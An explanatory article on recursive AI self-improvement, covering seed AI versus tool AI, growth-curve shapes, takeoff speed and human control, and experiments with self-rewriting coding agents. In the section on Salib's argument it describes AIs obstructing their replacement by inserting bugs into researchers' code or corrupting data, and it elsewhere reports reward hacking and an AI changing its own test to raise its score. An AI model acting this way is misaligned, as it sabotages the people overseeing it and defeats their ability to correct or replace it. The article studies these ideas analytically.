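# Self-improving AI: what makes its progress steeper or flatter, and how speed affects human control

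## Seed AI, tool AI and the shape of a capability curve

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which then helps more. People may still do part of the work in each round. The idea dates from the 1960s. Since then, people have asked whether an AI that can redesign itself gains ability faster than a tool that people improve, and whether people could still understand, correct and stop such an AI while it was improving.

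### I. J. Good's argument

The classic version comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (fuller quotation on the e-book site Bookmate).

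Good's premises support only one step, in which people build a machine and that machine designs a better one. An explosion requires each new machine to design a better one in turn, without the gains dwindling. Good took this repetition for granted, and his summary of the paper simply assigns the design of all later machines to ultraintelligent ones.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the missing premise explicit in *The Singularity* by restating the argument as a mathematical induction. The series starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than both its maker and any human, and δ is the gap in intelligence between that machine and its maker. The argument works only if every machine in the series can create another that exceeds it by at least δ. This condition rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate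 increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

That thesis could be false. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. The gains might also shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving continues, the loop never stops, but no machine gets more than about 21% above the starting level. With a steady 10% gain per round, ten rounds would multiply the starting level by 2.6. If each gain were a tenth larger than the one before (10%, 11%, 12.1%), ten rounds would multiply it by 4.4. All three loops look the same in the first round. Only the loop with growing gains is self-amplifying, meaning that a small gain in one round produces a larger gain in the next.

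In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists three requirements for an intelligence explosion. The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models; it must be self-amplifying; and it must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert accepts that AI now improves AI, but expects friction to break all three assumptions.

### Seed AI

A seed AI is an AI that gains ability mainly by understanding and rewriting its own design. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) explains the mechanism. At first, the quality of each component depends on the human programmers. Once the AI has improved a component, that component's quality also depends partly on the AI's own ability. If the AI as a whole later improves, it may be able to go back and improve the component again.

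In most familiar cases of accelerating growth, the improver does not become more intelligent. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but the brains that do the learning have stayed essentially the same. Yudkowsky calls a process weakly self-improving when a constant improver works on a growing stock of results, and strongly self-improving when the results also make the improver more intelligent.

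Yudkowsky did not conclude from this that the curve would be steep, at least in its early stages. He expected a young seed AI to be weak and its programmers to do nearly all the improving. He saw no reason in the history of human culture to expect even exponential growth at that point, or to expect growth to stay as slow as exponential later. Progress would depend on whether each improvement revealed enough new opportunities to reach the next one. He compared the process to a row of dominoes, where the size of the final effect depends on the spacing of the dominoes and hardly at all on the first push.

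In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will serve its goal better. Chalmers cites it as a theoretical case of self-improvement that could begin below human level, but notes that nobody had implemented one and that the practical obstacles were large.

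### Tool AI

A tool AI answers or computes on request, pursues no goals of its own and cannot freely change itself. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued in 2012 that people should take tool AI more seriously as a safer route to advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which predicts how possible routes would turn out, scores them and displays the best. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. An agent could run the same search, but it would then carry out the best action instead of displaying it.

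Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, renamed this proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". This name separates two properties that the word "tool" combines: the system shows plans without executing them, and it does not rewrite itself. Either property can occur without the other. A high-frequency trading program places orders within microseconds without human approval, but it does not rewrite its own code. An AI could also do nothing but answer questions and still rewrite its code between them. Self-modification matters most for the speed of improvement. Both properties matter for human control, though Yudkowsky doubts that displaying an answer gives people much ability to check it. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

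An AI kept as a tool can still be part of the improvement loop. If engineers ask a tool for a better training method and then use that method to build the next tool, this is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with people carrying out some of the steps. Whether the human steps make the loop much slower than a seed AI's is disputed.

Some companies use a narrower definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says of that stage, "We are not there yet". The systems that AI companies use in their own research work as agents, sometimes for hours at a time, so they are not tools in Karnofsky's sense. They edit software used to build later models, but people still set their goals, and they are not seed AIs because they do not redesign themselves as they work.

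### Three meanings of "flatter"

The slope of a capability curve is the rate at which capability grows on a stated scale. "Steeper" and "flatter" compare slopes, but in arguments about self-improving AI, "flatter" can mean that capability grows at a lower percentage rate, that this rate falls over time instead of rising, or that growth stops at a lower ceiling. The table shows five imaginary systems that each start at 100 points.

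| How the system grows | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Grows 50% every year | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 759 |
| Accelerates: 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 100 | 150 | 240 | 408 | 734 | 1,395 |
| Gains 50 points every year | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
| Doubles every year up to a ceiling of 800 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

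The system that doubles every year and the one that grows 50% every year both have a constant growth rate and no ceiling, so they differ only in how high that rate is.

The accelerating system and the system that gains 50 points a year both grow by 50% in year one, so nobody could tell them apart at the end of that year. Neither has a ceiling. By year five, the accelerating system's annual growth rate has risen to 90%, while the other's has fallen to about 17% because 50 points is a shrinking share of its total. At the end of year five, the accelerating system has four times the capability of the other.

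The two systems that double differ only in the ceiling, which has no effect for three years. People can therefore look at the same record of progress and disagree about what comes next. Lambert, in Interconnects, warns that "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off). Anthropic also allows that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, but considers this unlikely and reports no sign of a bend so far. Lambert forecasts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Taken literally, that describes the system that gains 50 points every year. That system's growth rate falls, but it has no ceiling.

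A curve can be flatter in one sense and steeper in another. The capped system stays ahead of the accelerating one through year four and falls behind in year five. If an AI becomes dangerous at 400 points, the ceiling of 800 gives no protection, and the capped system becomes dangerous first. If the threshold is 1,000 points, the capped system never reaches it. We can therefore conclude very little about safety from the bare claim that one kind of AI would have a "flatter" curve.

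The shape of a capability curve depends on the scale used to measure capability. Chalmers points out that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, a system that doubles in capability every year follows a straight line. Tests also have maximum scores, so a curve based on test scores must eventually flatten as they near the maximum, even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench, a test in which AI models repair real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years, which leaves them little room to rise further.

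There may also be no single "capability" to plot. Chalmers shows that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs one ability that helps to produce more of itself, plausibly programming, and a correlation between that ability and others people care about. If the correlation is strong for scientific work and weak for wisdom, an AI's curve could be steep for scientific work and nearly flat for wisdom.

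### Takeoff and control

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Chalmers suggests that the endpoint is an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and considers a hundredfold multiple of human intelligence as one possible measure. If the systems in the table start at human level and must reach 10,000 points, the one that doubles every year takes under seven years, the accelerating one gets there during its eighth year, and the one that grows 50% a year takes a little over eleven. The system that gains 50 points a year needs 198 years, and the capped system never reaches 10,000. Chalmers conservatively allowed decades for the step from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence, but thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable.

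Takeoff could also be shorter because each round is quicker than the last, even if no round adds more. Chalmers calls the extreme case a speed explosion. In this scenario, human-level AI designers take two years to double processor speed. Running on the new processors, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would end it well before that, but possibly at speeds far beyond the human range.

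People expect a steep capability curve to make an AI harder to control because they need time to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. If the curve is steep enough, the AI could pass the point where correction still works before they finish.

AI already does a large part of AI research in late 2026. At Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by the evaluation group METR that put progress at Anthropic at roughly twice its earlier rate. People still choose most of the problems and judge the results. This is close to the stage that Yudkowsky called "strongly" programmer-dominated, in which the AI has taken over a significant share of the work but overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. In later stages, the AI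 makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, then matches their contribution, then exceeds it. Open-ended self-improvement, Yudkowsky's term for the point from which progress could continue without programmers, lies beyond those stages. In 2002 he wrote that nobody knew where that point was, or how fast progress would be after it.

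## Why a self-modifying AI might improve faster than a tool, and why it might not

Yudkowsky argued in his 2002 paper and a series of 2008 blog posts that a seed AI would improve faster than a tool. Evolution and human brains have produced better and better things while changing very little themselves, but a seed AI would also improve itself as the designer. The argument has several premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

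### The argument from recursion

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky treats evolution and human thought as optimisation processes. An optimisation process searches a huge range of possible designs and finds the rare ones that meet some standard. He separates the process from its products. Evolution works through mutation, reproduction and selection, and this process is far simpler than a product such as a cat.

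Occasionally, a product of evolution has changed how evolution works. Sexual reproduction, for example, allowed genes from different lines to combine. Such events are so rare that biologists use them to divide the history of life. Between them, evolution sped up only because each adaptation made others possible, as discoveries do in science. Writing and the scientific method have helped people think better, but they have not changed the brain itself.

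A simple model shows how a designer that improves itself could change the pace of progress. Suppose knowledge K grows each year by c × K, where c is the ability of the minds doing the research. If c is constant, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year. In a seed AI, some of the new knowledge would go into raising c. If c rises in proportion to K, the growth rate doubles whenever K doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. But research may get harder as it advances. If a doubling of K halves what the same effort yields, the two effects cancel and growth returns to a constant percentage.

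The next premise is that an AI would be good at improving software. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that people program badly because nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. He compared a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex. An AI with a built-in sense for code might surpass people at programming well before it matched them at other things. It would also never get bored, and could run simple reasoning steps very fast. This premise has held up well, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code. But that ability came from training on large amounts of text and code rather than from a built-in sense.

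Self-improvement becomes open-ended only if some improvements make the AI better at thinking of new kinds of improvement. Skill at programming is not enough. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can find many improvements in a piece of code, but it stops once it has made them all. In Yudkowsky's next stage, an AI searches for improvements, and each further step of the same size takes exponentially more computing power.

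*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from November 2008, compares the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to with k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes in a nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor from layers of graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. At the 57th layer, k reached 1.0006, and the reactor's neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, the chain reaction would have died out, as it does whenever k is below 1.

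Yudkowsky concedes that an AI would not grow as smoothly as a reactor. An AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each round needs a new idea. The comparison shows that a small change in k, the strength of the feedback loop, can determine whether growth continues or fades, but it doesn't provide an estimate of k for AI.

A common objection is that each equal step in intelligence might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that the later steps towards human intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single line of descent, which we study because it led to us. Yudkowsky called his reasoning analogical and suited at best to qualitative predictions. Yudkowsky (2006) had also told a mailing list that many of his opinions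 had changed since the 2002 paper.

The argument is a good reason not to extrapolate a self-improving AI's progress from economic history, but it doesn't show that this progress would be steep. Yudkowsky says the loop does nothing if the AI is too weak to improve itself much.

Past progress may also have been more recursive than he acknowledges. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. If we count an engineer and their software together as the designer, part of that designer has improved with every generation of chips. A seed AI would then differ from earlier designers in how much of itself it could change.

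### What a system may change

"Self-modification" can mean anything from rewriting a prompt to designing a new chip. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, distinguishes improvements to hardware, learning, code and goals. Current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which there are billions or more. The following division is more useful for these systems.

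| Part | What the AI may change | What stays fixed | How much of the loop this closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and surrounding software | Its instructions, memory, tools and the program that divides up its work | The network | A small part, because the same network has to find every later improvement |
| Weights | The numbers inside the network | The network's layout and the learning procedure | More, because the improver itself changes, but always by the same procedure |
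| Training method | The data, layout, learning procedure and code for experiments | The chips | Most of the software loop |
| Chips | The design and manufacture of processors | Energy, materials and the laws of physics | Nearly all of it, if the AI may also change the other three |

People can define "limited self-modification" exactly by specifying which parts the AI may change, how many rounds it may run and whether a person must approve each change. An AI that may rewrite its own prompts for ten rounds has limited self-modification. So does one that may redesign its training method but needs approval before each training run. The second could improve much further, even with the approval requirement.

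Self-modification also requires a way to judge whether a change is an improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a technical paper that calls every improvement loop "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". For code, the signal can be a test that the program passes or fails, but other parts of AI research have no such test. Lambert points out in Interconnects that agents can already lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, but that a lower loss does not always make a model more useful to people. An AI that could also change the test could raise its score without improving. Any limit on self-modification therefore needs to cover who controls the test.

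Limited self-modification could still achieve a lot. Turchin expects diminishing returns at every level, but argues that small gains at several levels could add up to a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion. For example, if one-off improvements to four parts each double a system's efficiency and the effects multiply, the system becomes 16 times as efficient and then plateaus.

### Can a neural network edit itself?

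A seed AI was supposed to read its own source code, understand what each piece was for and write something better. Neural networks make this difficult. People write the program that trains a network, but the training process sets the weights, and nobody labels them or arranges them by purpose. An AI with a complete list of its own weights would be much like a person with a detailed scan of their own brain, who has all the information but little idea of what to change.

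An AI can get around this problem by working on the training program, which is ordinary code that it can read. It can propose a better learning procedure and use it to train a new network. The loop still exists, but each round now builds a successor and may require an expensive training run. A seed AI of the original kind could have tested a rewrite at almost no cost.

This objection weakens the case for a sudden takeoff by self-editing. It also narrows the distinction between a seed AI and a tool. If both improve AI by changing a training program and rerunning it, they differ only in how much of that work people do.

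### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky thought that an AI could be extremely useful without acting on its own. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum user's repost of part of his 2012 essay, argues that a tool and an agent can differ by a single instruction. If a program keeps calculation separate from action, the programmer can leave out the instruction to act. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it and explain why.

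He gave three reasons for doubting that self-improvement would force developers to build agents. First, self-improving programs had not led to many explosions so far. Second, developers could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement to produce a new tool. Third, an AI able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be powerful enough to be very useful as a tool.

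The second reason matters most for the slope. During those rounds, the tool might improve as fast as a seed AI would, and its curve would be flatter only in that people had chosen where it stopped. One reader of the essay added that a tool could also recommend changes to its own program and leave people to install them.

In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a record of a phone call and follow-up emails, Karnofsky argues that a tool's ability could jump without any self-modification. Once people knew how to make a machine do arithmetic, machines surpassed people at it almost immediately by running a method that people already understood. If people learned how to turn data into predictions as well as the brain does, a computer running that method might surpass them just as quickly.

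Tallinn asked what would happen if the owner of such a tool had it suggest improvements to its own code, which he thought would be the most tempting use for its developer. A short "master" program could repeatedly send the tool this question and install every answer, turning it into a self-improving system. Karnofsky expected an owner to ask for medicines or weapons first. He also doubted that a better prediction method would be easy to find, because evolution had developed the human one through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and a tool would not have that opportunity.

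Tallinn was right that developers would use early AI systems to help build later ones, much as programmers use a compiler to compile its next version. Karnofsky agreed that this was likely, but he saw it as people working with tools, which he thought was very different from an AI rewriting itself alone. Work at AI companies in 2026 still fits his description in one respect, because people choose most of the problems. His view that useful self-improvement would come only with or after strong general ability now looks less accurate, because AI began to do a large share of the work in AI research before any system could do all of it.

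### Recursion through many tools

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler went further than Karnofsky and argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a limited job. One of those jobs would be to develop new services, so AI could improve AI without any single system that rewrites itself or pursues its own goals.

Drexler's more recent essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that recursive improvement has already begun. Researchers used to work out by hand the equations for adjusting a neural network's weights. Software such as Theano automated that work, which let far more people build networks. Other programs now search for good network layouts, write faster code for chips or choose training settings, sometimes at less than a tenth of the cost of older methods. Many of these tools are themselves AI systems, and the research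 they speed up improves them in turn.

In this account, no single tool has to be general, because people and coordinating software can combine many narrow ones. Drexler expects progress to build up gradually and compound. He argues that removing one bottleneck makes a modest difference, while removing all of them would be revolutionary.

His examples show that recursive improvement does not require a self-rewriting agent, but they do not show how fast it goes. One of them is AutoML, software that searches automatically for good network designs and settings. Lambert writes in Interconnects that there was great excitement about AutoML while he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, but that it never changed his job. A tool can save a lot of effort on one task and still have little effect on the field if that task was a small part of the work.

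### Why tools tend to become agents

If tools do improve more slowly because people have to act on their answers, developers have a reason to remove people from that step. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this makes tool AI unstable, for two reasons.

The first reason is economic. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. To go any faster, the firm has to remove the person, and it gains more by doing so as the software gets faster.

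Human approval could slow one kind of self-modification very little and almost stop another, depending on how long the other steps take. If a training run lasts 90 days and a person needs one day to approve the result, approval takes up about 1% of the round. If an AI can find and test a change to its prompts in an hour, a day for approval takes up 96% of the round.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players may consult chess programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later they mainly chose between moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. It is much harder to tell when a person has stopped improving the choice of research problems, because research doesn't have the clear rules and undisputed winners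 of chess.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better. A system that can act can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop. In medicine, researchers who analyse a trial's results as they come in can often reach an answer with a fraction of the patients a fixed plan would need. Neural networks similarly benefit from choosing which parts of an input to focus on, or how much computation to use on a problem.

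He adds a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It also compares the best possible systems, and the ones people build may be worse. An agent that scores higher on average could still make a few disastrous mistakes that a person would have caught.

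Gwern was largely right about what companies would want, since they now use agents in their own research. Some of the actions on his list, such as choosing training data or changing a network's design, are also forms of self-modification. But an AI that picks its own examples within a procedure that people wrote is still far from a seed AI. Companies can give a system more freedom to act and still decide separately which of its parts it may change.

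### How much of a gain reaches the successor

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers a way to separate how strong the self-improvement loop is from whether people are in it. Its mathematical model covers the whole system that produces new AI, including researchers, computers and tests. Better AI could raise the productivity of later research by some amount, a. Only a fraction of that potential gain survives the development process and reaches the next system. This fraction, called the "operational closure" and written χ, lies between 0 and 1, so the loop delivers a gain of χ × a.

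A laboratory that keeps people in the process can have a stronger feedback loop than one that automates all of it. Suppose a new model could make research 10% more productive if laboratories could use everything it produced. In one laboratory, people quickly check the model's ideas and put the good ones into the next model. If the laboratory captures 80% of the potential gain, it becomes 8% more productive. A second laboratory lets AI agents run the whole process, but many of their changes fail the final tests or never make it into the next model. If it captures only 20%, the gain is 2%.

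People can even raise closure by throwing out bad ideas early. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which agents did the engineering for research projects but kept pursuing approaches that were obviously failing. He also warns that a swarm of agents with the same training may keep producing similar ideas, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. A person who redirects the agents would slow that round, but more of its work might be worth keeping.

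Closure can change as a laboratory grows. A team that can carefully check 20 proposals a day may miss most of the good ones when it receives 2,000. Burtsev notes that a shortage of chips for experiments can have the same effect. The first laboratory's advantage could therefore disappear as AI produces more ideas, unless its people find a faster way to check them.

You can't tell how strong the loop is from speed alone. A company that buys more chips and hires more researchers may progress faster without getting any better at turning AI's gains into better AI, while a self-amplifying loop can run so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. In Burtsev's model, a loop amplifies itself if the gain it delivers outweighs the growing difficulty of research. Several laboratories that share their improvements can also form a self-amplifying loop together, even when none of them has one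 alone. That fits Drexler's picture of many tools and many people, and it means that examining one company may not be enough to find the loop.

These results come from a model. Current tests measure how well AI does research tasks, but Burtsev points out that they do not yet measure how much a better AI research assistant speeds up the development of the next one. Until someone measures that, we cannot say whether a more autonomous process has higher or lower closure in practice.

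Seed AI differs from tools in its autonomy and self-modification, which can affect the slope in different ways. Permission to change more parts may increase the potential gain. Fewer human steps may shorten each round, but they raise closure only if the AI's own tests are at least as good as people's judgment.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

People who worry about seed AI usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that if a more capable AI could threaten people because its goals differ from theirs, it could threaten the AI that built it for the same reason. Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave.

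In his main example, people train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, but it learns a slightly different goal, bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. It then trains a more capable successor using the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and learns to pursue casting instead. It makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's goal it wastes metal that could have been bent, so the first AI would have done better not to build it.

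Giving the successor the same rewards does not guarantee the same goals. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An AI also could not easily copy its real goals into a successor, because they are spread across billions of weights that it cannot interpret. The same problem stops a neural network from editing itself, and it would stop the AI from checking its successor's goals.

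Salib argues that making exact copies of itself would also be risky for the AI. If its goal is to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, each copy becomes a competitor. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended. Running on faster chips would be less risky, but the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. Salib thinks AI will probably gain them in that order, because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The AI would wait until it could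 build a successor safely, which would give people time to solve the same problem first.

If an AI learned to control its successors' goals before it could improve itself, it would have no reason to delay improving itself. Salib answers that this order is likely only if controlling goals is easier than improving AI, in which case people should be able to control an AI's goals too. The economist Joshua Gans had earlier used formal models to reach a similar conclusion about self-improvement, but he assumed that an AI could never learn to control its successors' goals.

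The most obvious reply is that the AI may not get to decide, since a company can train a better model whether or not the current one would choose to. Salib accepts this, and suggests that a few capable AIs might cooperate to prevent such training, for instance by inserting bugs into researchers' code or corrupting their data. That would slow progress, but it would also mean that people had already lost control of their own research.

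Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive, which gives an AI another reason to obstruct its replacement. But competition might also push an AI to build its own successor. If it expected people to replace it anyway, it might prefer a successor with roughly similar goals to one whose goals it had no part in choosing.

There has been no sign of Salib's plateau so far. When he was writing in 2024, GPT-4 could already explain why building a more capable AI would be dangerous for the AI that built it. Since then, models have done more and more of the work on their own successors, and progress at Anthropic has sped up. This is only weak evidence against his argument, because he was describing AIs with roughly human ability and goals of their own, and today's models may not have stable goals to protect. It does show that an AI can explain the danger and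 still help build its successor.

Salib's argument also leaves out tools. He says in a note that people might improve other AI by using a narrow AI that has no awareness of its own goals, and calls this a serious danger. Such a system would have no reason to stop. If Salib is right, a seed AI with its own goals might level off at about human ability, while tools that people use went on improving past it.

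## What self-modifying systems have done in experiments

Since 2025, researchers have built AI systems that rewrite parts of themselves and keep the changes that raise their scores on a test. The scores have usually risen, but this may only mean that the systems have become better at the tested task. Self-improvement can amplify itself only if the systems get better at finding further improvements, which higher scores alone do not show.

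Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, express one round of improvement as a formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

A self-modifying system changes some part of itself, such as its code, over repeated rounds. In each round, a mechanism called the improver proposes changes, tests them and uses the results to decide which to keep. The modified part can get better many times over while the improver stays the same, which is close to what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the improver gets better too.

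### Agents that rewrite their own software

In most experiments, the language model has stayed fixed and an agent has rewritten only the software around the model, which costs far less than training a new one.

The mathematical proofs of improvement that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires are out of reach for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, relied on tests instead. Their first agent was a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated five steps:

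1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

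After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%, up from 20%, of a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, which tests the repair of real software bugs. That run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set result is the better guide, because an agent that scores highest among dozens on the same 50 tasks has probably had some luck.

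The agents modified themselves to view and edit a few lines at a time instead of a whole file. They also began making several attempts at each task and using a language model to pick the best one.

To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. This version improved early but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the agents became better at improving agents, which makes sense because rewriting an agent is a programming task. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have led to much more improvement.

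People wrote the rule for choosing which agent to build on next, and the agents could not change it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a "greedy" version of the system, which always builds on the best agent so far, reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench. About a third of the 30-point gain may therefore have depended on the original rule.

Later systems kept the basic design. The Mendel Gödel Machine has the highest scores of those listed in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). Its predecessors edited an agent after examining one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added two other kinds of edit. One compares an agent's attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness. The other compares two agents from different branches of the archive on the same task, so that an agent that failed can adopt what worked for the other.

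Liu and colleagues tested this system against HGM, an earlier successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both started from the same agent and had the same small budget of 200 evaluations and 24 self-edits. The table shows the share of tasks each system solved before and after self-editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine attempted a different selection of tasks, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

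| System | Language model | Self-edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (o3-mini when solving Polyglot tasks) | 80 | 20.0% → 50.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| HGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 68.3% → 73.3% | 50.8% → 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 68.3% → 78.3% | 50.8% → 93.2% |

The two later systems were tested on a selection of 60 SWE-bench tasks, so the Mendel machine's lead over HGM there is three tasks. Its lead on Polyglot is much larger. The new software also raised the SWE-bench score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that had played no part in the search, from 45% to 75%, so the improvements were not all specific to one model.

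The improver got better between HGM and the Mendel machine because people redesigned how agents edit themselves. The language model mattered even more. Switching to a newer model improved performance more than two weeks of self-modification had with an older one. The two later systems started at 68.3% on SWE-bench, well above the 50% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after 80 rounds.

### Measuring the improver

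The company Weco AI tried the same approach on an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and designing algorithms. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called AIDE². In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites of the agent and kept seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The rewritten agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four tests not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting.

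The eight days of self-improvement built on the engineers' two years of work rather than replacing it, because the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites. That agent stayed the same throughout the run. Five of the seven successful rewrites came in the first half, so improvements became rarer as the run went on.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, in which the best agent from the first half of the run did the rewriting. If the loop had begun to amplify itself, this agent should have been a better improver than the engineers' agent. Over three runs of 50 rounds each, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent from the same starting point. It came close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, while the engineers' agent took about 40. Three runs are too few to show whether that difference was real, and the researchers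 thought a decisive test would cost too much.

The rewriting also changed behaviour that nobody had selected for. On a separate set of tasks about making chips run code faster, reward hacking (raising a measured score without a matching real gain) fell from 55% of cases with the original agent to 32% with the final one. The final agent also contained a patch for a scoring script that had crashed whenever a single test failed. The patch repaired the script without inflating the score.

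Weco's researchers could not say which parts of the final agent made it better. One rule the system had added for choosing between solutions never changed a choice. People who want to check a self-modifying system by reading its code will have to separate useful changes from ones that have no effect.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent could also rewrite the part that decides what to modify. To measure skill at improving more directly, they froze an improver, gave it 50 rounds to produce better agents for a task, and recorded the gain from the starting agent to the best new one. They call this measure imp@50.

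The system first worked on two tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Zhang and colleagues then moved its improvers to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gain was 0.0 with the original improver and 0.630 with the new ones. When the researchers moved only the improver, without the task-solving part, the gain was still 0.620. The system had become better at improving agents, and that skill carried over to a new subject. Among other things, it had learned to record which changes had worked and to consult those notes before making more changes.

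The original agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Part of the gain came from fixing that, so the difference looks larger than it was.

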